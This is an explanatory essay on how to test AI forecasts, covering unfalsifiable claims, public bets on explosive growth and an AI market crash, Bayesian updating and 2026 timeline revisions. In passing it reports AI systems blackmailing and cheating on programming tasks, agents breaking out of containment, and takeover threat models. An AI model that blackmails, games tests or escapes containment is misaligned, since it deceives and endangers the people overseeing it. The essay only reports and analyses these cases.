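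Promoters of AI also have ways to explain disappointing results. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, explained at Harvard why American productivity had not jumped even though AI can do more every few months. According to 赵 (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a report in Chinese, he said that companies must first pay to reorganise their data and their work, so returns fall before they rise, in a J-shaped curve. This could be an excuse, since any disappointing figure could be attributed to the dip. But it also implies that the companies that reorganised first should gain first. If they are no more productive than their rivals after several years, the explanation has failed.

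### Missing dates and sliding dates

Predictions of a crash are hard to falsify when they have no deadline. The title of Robin Hanson's 2016 essay, *This AI boom will also bust*, would come true even if the industry didn't collapse until 2040. A prediction that names a cause can have the same problem. According to Fortune (2025), the commentator Scott Galloway thought the most likely trigger for a crash was "the implosion of OpenAI". People would know what to look for, but not how long to wait before deciding he was wrong.

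Promoters of AI also often make their predictions hard to falsify by using the word "could". Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei as saying that AI could push economic growth to about 10 to 15% a year. Because he said "could", ordinary growth for the next twenty years would not contradict him.

Predictions with very distant dates are also hard to falsify. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Asterisk reports that the median superforecaster's probability fell from 5% to 2.5% during the tournament, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25%. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, and they did not converge either. The growth question is clear, but a negative answer can't be confirmed until the end of the century, and most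 of the people who disagreed about it won't live that long.

A campaigner against AI companies who posts as Remmelt made a prediction that is easier to test. In August 2024 he gave at least an 80% chance that, within five years, investment in AI would fall sharply and AI shares would crash, with both staying down for at least three months. His comment appears in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*. He did not say how large a fall would count, but it should be fairly clear by September 2029 whether he was right.

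Other forecasts are hard to falsify because the forecaster keeps moving the date. By the time each of Elon Musk's forecasts of self-driving Teslas failed, he had replaced it with a new one. The remedy is to grade the whole series. Even if Musk had meant only that the chance was 50% each year, and the years were independent, ten failures in a row would have a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The years were not independent, because a single mistake about how hard driving is could explain all ten failures, but if so, he went ten years without correcting that mistake.

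Gary Marcus has also pushed back the date of his "wall", though to his credit he openly admitted that he had announced it too soon. Forecasters can reasonably revise a date when the evidence changes, as Daniel Kokotajlo has done in both directions. Always revising in the same direction is more suspicious, because a forecaster who notices the pattern should be able to correct for it.

### Words that nobody has defined

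In 2023 Amodei speculated that human-level AI "could happen in two or three years", according to Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*. Three years later, AI has solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems but has also lost most of a café's money. Whether Amodei was right depends on which result matters more in judging whether AI is "human-level".

One person's forecasts can also differ by decades depending on how "AGI" is defined. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who was then sceptical of rapid progress, discussed his dates under his post with Besiroglu, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. If "AGI" meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years. If it meant radically transforming the human condition, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047. Quoted without the definition, he could sound like an enthusiast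 or a sceptic.

Among sceptical claims, those about "real understanding" are the hardest to falsify. A critic can say after every success that the machine still doesn't really understand, and no result will prove her wrong unless she has said what understanding would let it do. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a concrete example when they predicted that a system trained only on text could not give useful advice about fighting off a bear. Their prediction failed, but it was better than most claims about understanding because people could check it.

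### Moving the standard, or learning from it

People once assumed that a computer would have to think to play good chess. When computers became good at it, critics decided that chess didn't require thought after all. Promoters call this moving the goalposts, but the critics had some justification, because the programs won by searching through enormous numbers of moves, a method that was little use for anything else.

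Second Thoughts argues that people discover the full extent of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Until driverless cars could stay in their lane, nobody could find out that pedestrians would disable them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into wet concrete. People who then expect more of a driverless car are applying what they have learned about driving.

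Lakatos's test helps separate this kind of learning from excuses. A critic who says the old test was poor should explain how the machine passed it without the ability in question, and the explanation should predict what the machine will fail at next. Second Thoughts did this in 2023. It suggested that GPT-4 had passed a biology exam with shallow reasoning and a vast store of knowledge, and that AI's recent successes were all on short tasks that needed no background or revision. It therefore doubted that simply making the models bigger would give them long-term memory or the ability to do large creative projects. The doubt about memory has held up fairly well, since models still don't retain what they learn on the job. Models have done better on long projects than it expected, but developers have also changed how they train them, so the improvement may not be due to size alone.

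It also matters whether an explanation comes before or after the result. Weeks before the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, a writer at Epoch AI set out what the contest might show about AI. After AI models earned gold-medal scores, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. This reasoning doesn't favour either side, even if it could look like an excuse for sceptics, because it also means that failing the sixth problem was hardly evidence against AI.

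Promoters of AI are more likely to lower a standard than to raise it. For example, the generous reading of Amodei's forecast about AI-written code limited it to his own company, but the forecast failed even then. Narrowing a claim after its deadline is no better than raising the standard after AI has met it.

### Forecasts that fit every outcome

Moll and Imas write that AI will affect growth with "long and variable lags". On its own, this phrase is consistent with a boom in 2028 or no boom at all, because it doesn't specify how long the lags could last. They avoid this problem by also giving a growth rate and a time limit, so readers know what would prove them wrong.

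A set of scenarios is also hard to falsify if nobody attaches probabilities to it. The three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues range from less than half a percentage point of extra growth by 2030 to explosive growth, so almost any plausible result will fall near one of them or between two. The economists present them as illustrations, and they are useful to a government that wants to prepare for several futures. The scenarios become misleading only if someone in 2030 picks the one closest to the actual result and says that the economists predicted it.

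### Tests that come too late

Some claims can't be decisively tested until it is too late for the answer to be useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers have to make AI safe while it is weak, but will find out whether they succeeded only when it is strong enough to kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". Its three authors are not neutral, since they work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

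The rest of their essay undermines this charge. They write that the theory would most naturally predict AI systems being caught plotting to kill everyone, which rarely happens, and that the bad behaviour the book lists, such as blackmail and cheating on programming tasks, looks human rather than alien. If these observations count against the theory, then it does rule something out. Their better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not say in advance how today's models would behave, and have since declared each new result compatible with their view. A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but people who make one can make it easier to test by saying what it implies about systems too weak to do much harm.

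Reassuring claims can have the same fault. If a sceptic says AI is decades away and there is plenty of time to prepare, nobody can be sure she was wrong until that time has nearly run out. A reader raised this objection to the bet Barnett and Besiroglu offered in 2022, saying that if they lost, everyone would find out dangerously late.

### Putting a price on disagreement

A bet makes two people agree on a date, a measurement and a price. The price also shows roughly how confident each of them is. Someone who risks a stake to win a gain breaks even, on average, when the probability of winning is

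stake / (stake + gain)

The table gives this figure for the people who were betting that something unusual would happen.

| Unusual event | Stake | Gain | Break-even probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth by the end of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% | Open |
| AI crash by the end of 2026 | $5,000 | $25,000 | 16.7% | Out of reach by early 2026 |
| Two of seven AI milestones by 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% | Sceptics conceded in 2023 |
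| The same by 2030 | $1,500 | $500 | 75% | Sceptics conceded in 2023 |

### The growth bet of August 2026

Ben Moll used the social network X to propose the first of these bets, and the parties agreed the terms over two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets them out. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

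MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in the United States, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its previous peak. The peak is the highest level in any quarter up to one year earlier. If *G*(*q*) is GDP per person in quarter *q*, the condition is

*G*(*q*) ≥ 1.15 × the highest *G* up to quarter *q* − 4

The time limit on the peak is essential because it means almost all of the rise in GDP per person has to come within a single year. If the bet compared 2033 with today, MacAskill's side could win without any help from AI, since ordinary growth of 2% a year would put GDP per person about 16% above its August 2026 level by the end of 2033.

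Measuring from the peak also excludes recoveries from recessions. Suppose GDP per person falls from 100 to 85 in a slump and is back at 98 a year later. It has grown by 15.3% that year but is still below its old peak, so the bet continues. The rule can also work against MacAskill's side. If GDP per person went from 85 to 114 in a year, it would have grown by 34% but be only 14% above the peak.

Under another clause, "per capita" counts only human beings. If statisticians one day added one AI system to the population for every person, official output per head would halve, and the figures might not show an economic explosion.

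The terms of the bet also set when the parties must stop disputing the data. Popper compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, which people reach under agreed rules but may still be wrong. A government release showing growth above 15.5% settles the bet at once. If the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions don't count. If the government abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides.

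Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on an economics blog, sides with Moll but considers the disagreement genuine and important. Taking a side in the bet does not require certainty. A person who thinks explosive growth has a 30% chance should be happy to bet on MacAskill's side, even though she expects to lose. If explosive growth has not come by 2034, that will not prove her estimate wrong.

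Moll could win the bet even if his published prediction failed. If growth reached 12% in 2032, he would collect $10,000, although he and Imas called growth above 10% extremely unlikely in their essay. The bet also leaves some of the promoters' predictions untested. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, whom Moll and Imas also quote, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. If the economy doubled in 2037, he would be proved right, even though his allies would have paid Moll three years earlier.

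### A crash bet that measured the wrong thing

In May 2025 Remmelt bet Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as at least two of these three events:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
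- Nvidia's revenue from data centres is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25%, and Abramovitch put it at about 4%. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, eight times the limit. By early 2026 both AI companies had earned enough to exceed their limits for both years, so Remmelt could no longer win, and Abramovitch asked for his money.

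The result is weak evidence about whether AI is in a bubble. Remmelt expected investors to lose confidence while most customers kept paying for their subscriptions. But all three criteria measure revenue, so the crash he thought most likely might not have won him the bet. He had wanted to use investment in AI start-ups, but Abramovitch worried that interest rates or tariffs could affect those figures, so they compromised on revenue. The bet was a fair test of whether AI products would keep their customers, as was Hanson's lost bet on GPT revenue. Remmelt's five-year forecast about investment is still open.

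### Seven milestones

The 2022 bet had the opposite problem, because its criteria were too easy. Barnett and Besiroglu were answering a post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven achievements and bet that no more than one of them would happen by 2026. They also offered a version that ran until 2030, at odds of three to one in their favour. The achievements were:

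- A score above 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam.
- A score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- A score above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test.
- A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.
- A training run that used 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of rented hardware.
- A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
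- A self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Within months, a model did so well on MATH that Barnett downloaded the problems and looked through them. He found that many were simple exercises, and he lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to 50%. He attributed the result to MATH being surprisingly easy rather than to language models being surprisingly good at mathematics.

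This explanation might have been an excuse, and an opponent offered a good way to test it, a second bet in which Barnett could replace MATH with a harder benchmark. Barnett declined because he knew of no other good benchmark and did not want to be careless again. His reasons were understandable, but declining left his explanation untested.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu followed in December, more than two years before the first deadline. In *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that his timelines had simply been too long, and that he had not noticed he would lose on existing trends unless progress slowed a lot. He did not blame the loss entirely on bad luck or bad tests, though he had missed that a program could pass all the programming test's checks and still be wrong. By the deadline, AI had passed the milestones in mathematics and on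 the benchmarks. The two in the physical world have remained unmet for longer, and the prediction about the robot was the only one Barnett still thought was right.

The bet did not fully address the post it was answering. To accept the 2030 version, a person had to believe that at least two milestones had a 75% chance of happening, while the post had given only a 30% chance to something more extreme. Another reader said that an AI could become dictator of every country without being able to wash dishes. Barnett could also lose the bet and still expect economic transformation to take decades, because he saw a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a transformed economy.

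### What the odds leave out

Money may be worth less to the winner than when he made the bet. The growth bet adjusts its payments for inflation, but $40,000 would also matter less to someone who had become far richer. If a dollar is worth half as much to MacAskill's side in a booming economy, a gain of $4 is worth $2, and the break-even probability rises from 20% to 33%. MacAskill has asked Moll to pay any winnings to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, but this helps only if money is still useful to such charities by then.

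The effect went the other way for Remmelt, who treated his bet as a hedge because he wanted money after a crash to organise resistance to weakened AI companies. He later cut his estimate of winning to one in eight. At that probability, the bet would lose him $1,250 on average, but if a dollar was worth twice as much to him after a crash, he needed only a 9% chance of winning to break even. The odds people accept therefore measure their beliefs only if a dollar is worth the same to them whether they win or lose.

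The economist Bryan Caplan and Barnett found a partial solution for a growth bet that runs until 2043. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* sets the payments at whatever $2,000 or $500 of American shares bought in July 2023 is worth when the bet ends. If AI makes the economy grow explosively, the shares should rise too.

Nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end, so Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky will repay him with a profit if humanity is still here in 2030. A pessimist who receives $1,000 today and promises to return $1,500 in five years is in effect borrowing at about 8.4% a year. If a bank would lend to her at 5%, she would owe it only $1,276, and neither debt would fall due if the world ended. The bank loan is therefore the better deal, however likely she thinks doom is. Her opponent also has to trust that somebody who expects the world to end will save enough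 to repay him.

The growth bet also carries a credit risk, because nobody has put money aside and Ho could owe $200,000 as late as 2034. The parties rely on each other's honour and reputation.

Some people avoid these problems by betting through the stock market. Strange Loop Canon notes that believers in AI doom, when asked why they don't bet on it, often answer that they bought Nvidia shares and got rich. But those shares would also do well if AI were an ordinary, profitable technology, so the profit doesn't show that the believers were right about doom.

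Even with perfect payment terms, a bet may measure something other than what people disagree about. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that prosperity could explode without GDP exploding, or the other way round. Growth in real consumption, the main part of real GDP, is an average of how fast the quantity of each good is growing, weighted by the share of spending that goes to it:

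growth = the sum of (spending share × growth in quantity)

When something becomes very cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it, so its growth adds less to total growth. Suppose AI doubles the quantity of some goods every year, but people spend only 5% of their money on them, while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is then 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 2%, or 6.9%. For total growth to reach 15%, the goods that double would need to make up more than 13% of all spending.

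Trammell also shows how a welcome invention can lower growth. In his example, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as before and can now enjoy music as well, but as they spend a larger share of their money on concerts, growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

Moll and Imas agree that GDP may miss some of what people gain from AI. If AI brought cheap cures for several common diseases by 2033 and GDP per person never rose by 15% in a year, MacAskill's side would still owe $60,000.

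## Which evidence should change a sceptic's mind, and by how much?

The odds in a bet show what two people believed when they made it. Similar arithmetic shows how far each of them should move when something new happens. The rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one view than under its rival. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the evidence shouldn't change anyone's mind, however impressive it is.

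### An illustration with numbers

Suppose a sceptic gives a fast view of AI progress a 10% chance and a slow view 90%, or odds of 1 to 9. AI then does something that had a 25% chance of happening if the fast view is right and a 2.3% chance if the slow view is. These numbers are only illustrative. The 2.3% is the superforecasters' 2022 forecast for an Olympiad gold medal, and the 25% is a guess at what a fast view might imply.

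likelihood ratio = 25 / 2.3 ≈ 11

new odds = 11 / 9 ≈ 1.2

new probability = 1.2 / 2.2 ≈ 55%

One result should move the sceptic from clear doubt about the fast view to thinking it slightly more likely than not. But if the fast view had implied only an 8.6% chance of the event, which was the experts' forecast in the same tournament, the likelihood ratio would be under 4 and her probability for the fast view would end up at 29%. People who agree that a result is striking can still disagree about how far to move, because they disagree about what the fast view predicted.

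The 2.3% also has to be the chance of the medal under the slow view alone, whereas a person's overall forecast includes some chance that the fast view is right. If she gives the fast view a 10% chance, and the medal a 25% chance under that view, that alone adds 2.5 percentage points to her forecast. A real superforecaster who said 2.3% must therefore have started with a lower chance of fast progress, or thought the medal less than 25% likely even if progress was fast.

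### Several results from one cause

Suppose AI then does something else that also had a 2.3% chance on the slow view and a 25% chance on the fast view. If the two results are unrelated, she multiplies her odds by 11 again and reaches 93%. But if the same model produced both, she already knows that such a model exists, so the second result is less surprising on either view. If its chance is now 70% on the slow view and 90% on the fast view, she multiplies her odds by only 1.3 and moves from 55% to 61%.

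OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 is an extreme case. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson counts 372 results in the release. One unreleased model produced them, so a sceptic should mostly treat them as a single piece of evidence. If she instead gave each result a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and multiplied the ratios together, her odds would rise more than a quadrillionfold.

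The number of problems the model failed to solve also matters. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Gary Marcus objects that OpenAI disclosed neither the failure rate nor the method, so nobody can tell how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. Suppose that, on the slow view, AI has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 hard problems. The chance of at least one success is then 63%, so a company that publishes only its successes will probably have something to announce whether or not the slow view is right.

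A problem that people named beforehand avoids this difficulty. In a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky says that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people most often named in advance as a warning sign, and that a week before the proof came, forecasters still expected it around 2035. Until then, he grants, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann proof is therefore stronger evidence than any single result from October, but because an expert mathematician helped, it is less surprising on the slow view than an unaided proof would have been.

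### When the expected event doesn't happen

If success would be evidence for the fast view, failure must be evidence against it. In the example, failure has a 75% chance under the fast view and a 97.7% chance under the slow view. The ratio is 0.77, so after a failure the sceptic should lower their probability for the fast view from 10% to just under 8%.

The fall to just under 8% is much smaller than the rise to 55%, but it is also much more likely. Before the result, she should give success a 4.6% chance overall. A 4.6% chance of ending at 55% and a 95.4% chance of ending just under 8% average out at 10%, her starting estimate. Anyone who expects future evidence to favour their own side on balance should already have changed their estimate.

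Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) applies this rule to the view that AI progress will be fast. Its author had thought unusually rapid progress in 2025 was quite plausible. When it didn't appear, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. Progress sped up soon afterwards, but the revision was reasonable given the evidence he had.

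How much an event's absence should count against the fast view depends on whether that view predicted the event. The sceptical post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argues against short timelines because its author sees no sign of AI reshaping the world. This is strong evidence against anyone who expected visible upheaval by the time the post was written, but weak evidence against *AI 2027*, which put its main events two years later.

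### Which evidence tests which claim

Sceptics make five claims: that reported gains are inflated, that human-level AI is far off, that current methods will stall, that economic effects will lag, and that AI will not greatly speed up its own development. No single kind of evidence tests all five. The table ranks seven kinds by how clearly each could show whether a sceptic or her opponent is right. The order is a judgement, and it would change for someone interested in only one claim.

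| Evidence | What it tests best | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials of real work | Inflated gains, and self-improvement if the work is AI research | Distance to human level, and a future stall |
| Fresh private tests | Inflated gains, and a stall if testers repeat them | Economic effects |
| Solved open problems | Inflated gains, and claims that current methods cannot do something | Economic effects |
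| Economy-wide productivity | Economic effects | The other four claims |
| Revenue | The claim that AI products are useless | Distance to human level, and self-improvement |
| Public benchmarks | A stall | Economic effects |
| Product demonstrations | The claim that AI cannot do a task at all | Nearly everything else |

Controlled trials should change a sceptic's mind most, because a participant's enthusiasm cannot decide the result. Programmers in METR's first trial felt that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, so reports of feeling faster are about as likely when AI doesn't help as when it does, which means their likelihood ratio is close to 1. A similar trial inside an AI company could randomly assign research projects to teams with newer or older models. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on trends and interviews, which make it harder to separate AI's contribution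 from other causes. However, a trial is weak evidence about the distant future, and a gain within one team may not reach the rest of the company.

Fresh private tests deal with contamination, but they share some of the limits of public ones. METR (2026) noted in January that none of its tasks required going back and forth with a person, so there was no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace someone on a three-year project. Even if an AI got an excellent score, a sceptic could still argue that much of the distance to human level remains.

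AI's solutions to open problems are strong evidence against the claim that it can only repeat what it has read. But they don't directly show how quickly hospitals will change, which is why Moll and Imas can accept an explosion in abilities and still rule out an explosion in growth.

Productivity is the only direct test on the list of whether AI is changing the whole economy, but it is a slow one. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) notes that American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively, showed growth of 0.2% over the year. The gap between these figures is larger than the effect most economists expect from AI at this stage.

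According to *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026), the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. If so, flat productivity is not evidence against AI's importance. But someone who relies on this argument to promote AI can't treat a productivity boom as strong confirmation, because the argument implies that the figures would look much the same whether or not AI was transforming the economy.

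Revenue is harder to fake than a benchmark score. It is good evidence against the view that AI products are worthless, but it does little to show that AI is more than an ordinary profitable technology, which would also earn a great deal. Rising scores on public benchmarks are evidence that progress has not stalled.

Companies choose what to demonstrate, so a good demonstration is likely whichever view is right. If the chance of success is 95% on the fast view and 80% on the slow view, a success favours the fast view by only about 1.2 to one. A failure would be stronger evidence, favouring the slow view by four to one, because its chance is 20% on the slow view and 5% on the fast view.

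### Where the starting odds come from

People who start with different odds will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Much of the difference in their starting odds comes from the comparison class, the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to take the outside view.

Technologies in general give the lowest starting odds. Williams calls this default scepticism. Crazy things rarely happen, and the superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest change in human history within a few years. A crude rule for turning past cases into a probability is

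chance that the next case succeeds = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

If none of 100 earlier technologies did what promoters now expect of AI, the rule gives about a 1% chance that AI will. Sceptics often cite past AI booms instead, which look like a closer match. If we count only the booms of the 1960s and the 1980s, neither of which produced human-level AI, the rule gives 25%, because two failures are too few to justify much confidence in a third. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 would move a forecaster who starts at 1% to about 10%, and one who starts at 25% to 78%.

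Major shifts in growth are a third possible class, but the forecast depends on whether the time between shifts is measured in years or in doublings of the economy. The change from farming to industry happened once in about ten thousand years, which suggests a chance of roughly 0.1% per decade. Robin Hanson's theory of eras suggests counting doublings instead. On his figures, the farming economy doubled every thousand years and gave way to industry after about ten doublings. An industrial economy that doubles every fifteen years reaches ten doublings in 150 years, so by that count another shift is already due. One interval is very weak evidence about the length of the next, whichever unit a forecaster uses.

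Recent economic history also offers competing precedents. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle notes that broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, and compares the extreme scenario of 15% growth with China's transformation over a quarter of a century. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, the sceptical side accepted that such episodes give AI-driven growth some chance, but pointed out that none of them is thought to have come from a sudden influx of intelligence. The fast-growing Asian economies could also adopt technology already invented elsewhere, whereas the United States would have to invent most of its own.

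### Why debate did not bring the two sides together

The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament tried to overcome such differences by rewarding people for explaining their reasoning and for predicting the other group's forecasts, which they could do well only if they understood the other side's best arguments. Even so, the AI experts' final median forecast for the chance of explosive growth by 2100 was ten times the superforecasters'.

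One of the sceptics in Asterisk's earlier debate wrote in the magazine in August 2026 that the explanation is weak arguments on both sides. Economic models, for instance, can produce anything from ordinary growth to infinite growth, depending on the assumptions, so someone who doubts the assumptions learns little from the result. People's views come mostly from a lifetime of evidence about how the world works, almost none of it about AI, and a few weeks of debate can't outweigh that.

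This explains the deadlock well, but not completely. Something persuaded the superforecasters to halve their estimate during the tournament, which moved them further from the experts.

Strong evidence would not necessarily have closed the gap either. If both groups had accepted a result with a likelihood ratio of 11, the superforecasters would have gone from 2.5% to 22% and the experts from 25% to 78%, but their odds would still have differed by the same factor. For the two groups to agree, the evidence would have to push both close to certainty.

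### Who changed their minds in 2026

Aaronson announced his change of mind a week after the Navier-Stokes result. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that in 2006 he and many other computer scientists used to say that AI would not take over without warning, and that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and AI began to solve Millennium problems. He says that both have now happened, and that he is applying the standard he held then. He has little patience with people who deny that AI will do something and then, once it does, say that no one ever denied it and name a new test.

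Aaronson's approach has the great merit of setting the standard before the result. However, he is reconstructing that standard from memory 20 years later, and solving any Millennium problem would have met it, which gave AI several chances. The signs also concern what AI can do and how it behaves, not how fast the rest of life will change, and he notes that he still unloads the dishwasher.

Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued that models could not learn on the job, shortened his forecast for different reasons. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected it by 2030. He cites METR's assessment of Anthropic and two sets of company figures. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000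 in one summer. At Anthropic, Claude led more than 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

The company figures are weaker evidence than they look. Spending measures how much people use AI, not what they gain from it, and Anthropic decides what counts as leading. Patel's main reason is mathematics. Toby Ord had written that there was very little evidence AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He thinks AI research needs it even less, because a company mainly wants to know whether a training method works, and a computer can check that.

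One critic answered that the hard part is defining a measure that AI cannot game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that such measures already exist, including a model's error when it predicts text it has not seen. He concedes that current models remain narrow, since GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. He has therefore changed his mind mostly about self-improvement, and still accepts much of what he used to say about the limits of present systems.

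In April, the AI Futures Project, which already expected fast progress, explained why it had brought forward its dates for automated programming. Daniel Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to four. He had also decided that full automation required a horizon of one year, at 80% success, instead of three. At a four-month doubling time, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied part of the data for the new trend and also led him to lower the requirement, so one model affected the forecast in more than one way. This is legitimate only if the model's usefulness in practice provided evidence that its measured horizon did not.

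By August the group had grown uneasy about time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear which horizon, if any, would amount to full automation of programming. They preferred to track how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and also tried extrapolating revenue.

METR's report then caused the largest revision. In November Lifland and colleagues reran their model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by the amount they inferred from the report. In the median one, an AI better at research than the best human teams arrived in February 2027. When they also required the smaller speed-up they estimated for May, the date moved later, because AI's contribution had grown more slowly than in many of those futures. This is Bayesian updating, but a result that was very unlikely under the model may mean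 that the model itself is wrong, and the few simulations that remain will share its mistakes. The team also used simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

### Who did not, and why

Marcus called the Riemann proof genuinely amazing, but argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that AI could not have found it alone. An exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months, which human-level AI would not have needed. This is a good reason not to announce human-level AI, but a poor one for leaving every other view unchanged, since Marcus had scoffed at a forecast of such progress 16 months earlier.

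Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, doubts one step in the fast view, the claim that AI could improve itself enormously with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast that Patel hosted, Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance within three years and says the evidence doesn't justify a higher figure. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Both agree that this isn't a huge difference and that even a 10 to 20% chance warrants serious planning. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

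Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, thinks the culture inside AI companies exaggerates the danger. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he observes that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were already very anxious a year earlier, and that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule. If the staff would be alarmed whichever view was right, their alarm has a likelihood ratio near 1. That is a reason to discount their alarm, but not METR's measurements.

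### Should the late revisers have moved sooner?

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many of the November revisions look like people correcting an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and he asks what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to show.

Someone who expected METR to confirm the companies' account should indeed have changed her mind before it did. But a company that benefits from seeming to be ahead might have said the same things whichever view was right, whereas METR could have reported a much smaller effect. It was therefore reasonable to wait for an outside check before making part of the revision, but less reasonable to delay the part that rests on mathematics, which anyone could have made in September.

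Mowshowitz also warns against changing one's view too much. He puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people now wrongly treat full superintelligence that year as the default. When progress is accelerating, a small error in the estimated rate can shift a forecast by years.

### What should move a believer

Believers in fast progress can soon test their view against the forecasts for 2027. Suppose, for illustration, that the fast view gives a 60% chance that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2027, and the slow view gives 5%. If it hasn't happened by then, someone who is now 80% confident in the fast view should lower her confidence to 63%. If the two views give 85% and 12% for the end of 2028, and it still hasn't happened, she should lower it to 41%. A deliberate pause in development would spoil the test, because AI might then miss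 the date even if the fast view were right.

Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027 has a similar deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes counting the prediction as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't fully or almost fully automate AI research, or do the other kinds of work the prediction implies. Staff at AI companies could judge this fairly easily, but outsiders might have to wait if the best models are still secret.

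Erdil has made two predictions for 2027 that anyone could check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and AI that can control robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects far more than this, so failure would count more heavily against his view. If Kokotajlo's view implies a 95% chance of these achievements and Erdil's implies 70%, failure would favour Erdil by six to one, while success would favour Kokotajlo by less than 1.4 to one.

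Believers in explosive growth should watch the economy over a longer period. If AI had automated most office work by 2030 but growth were still around 2% in 2035, they would have overestimated AI's effect on growth, even though they were right about its abilities.
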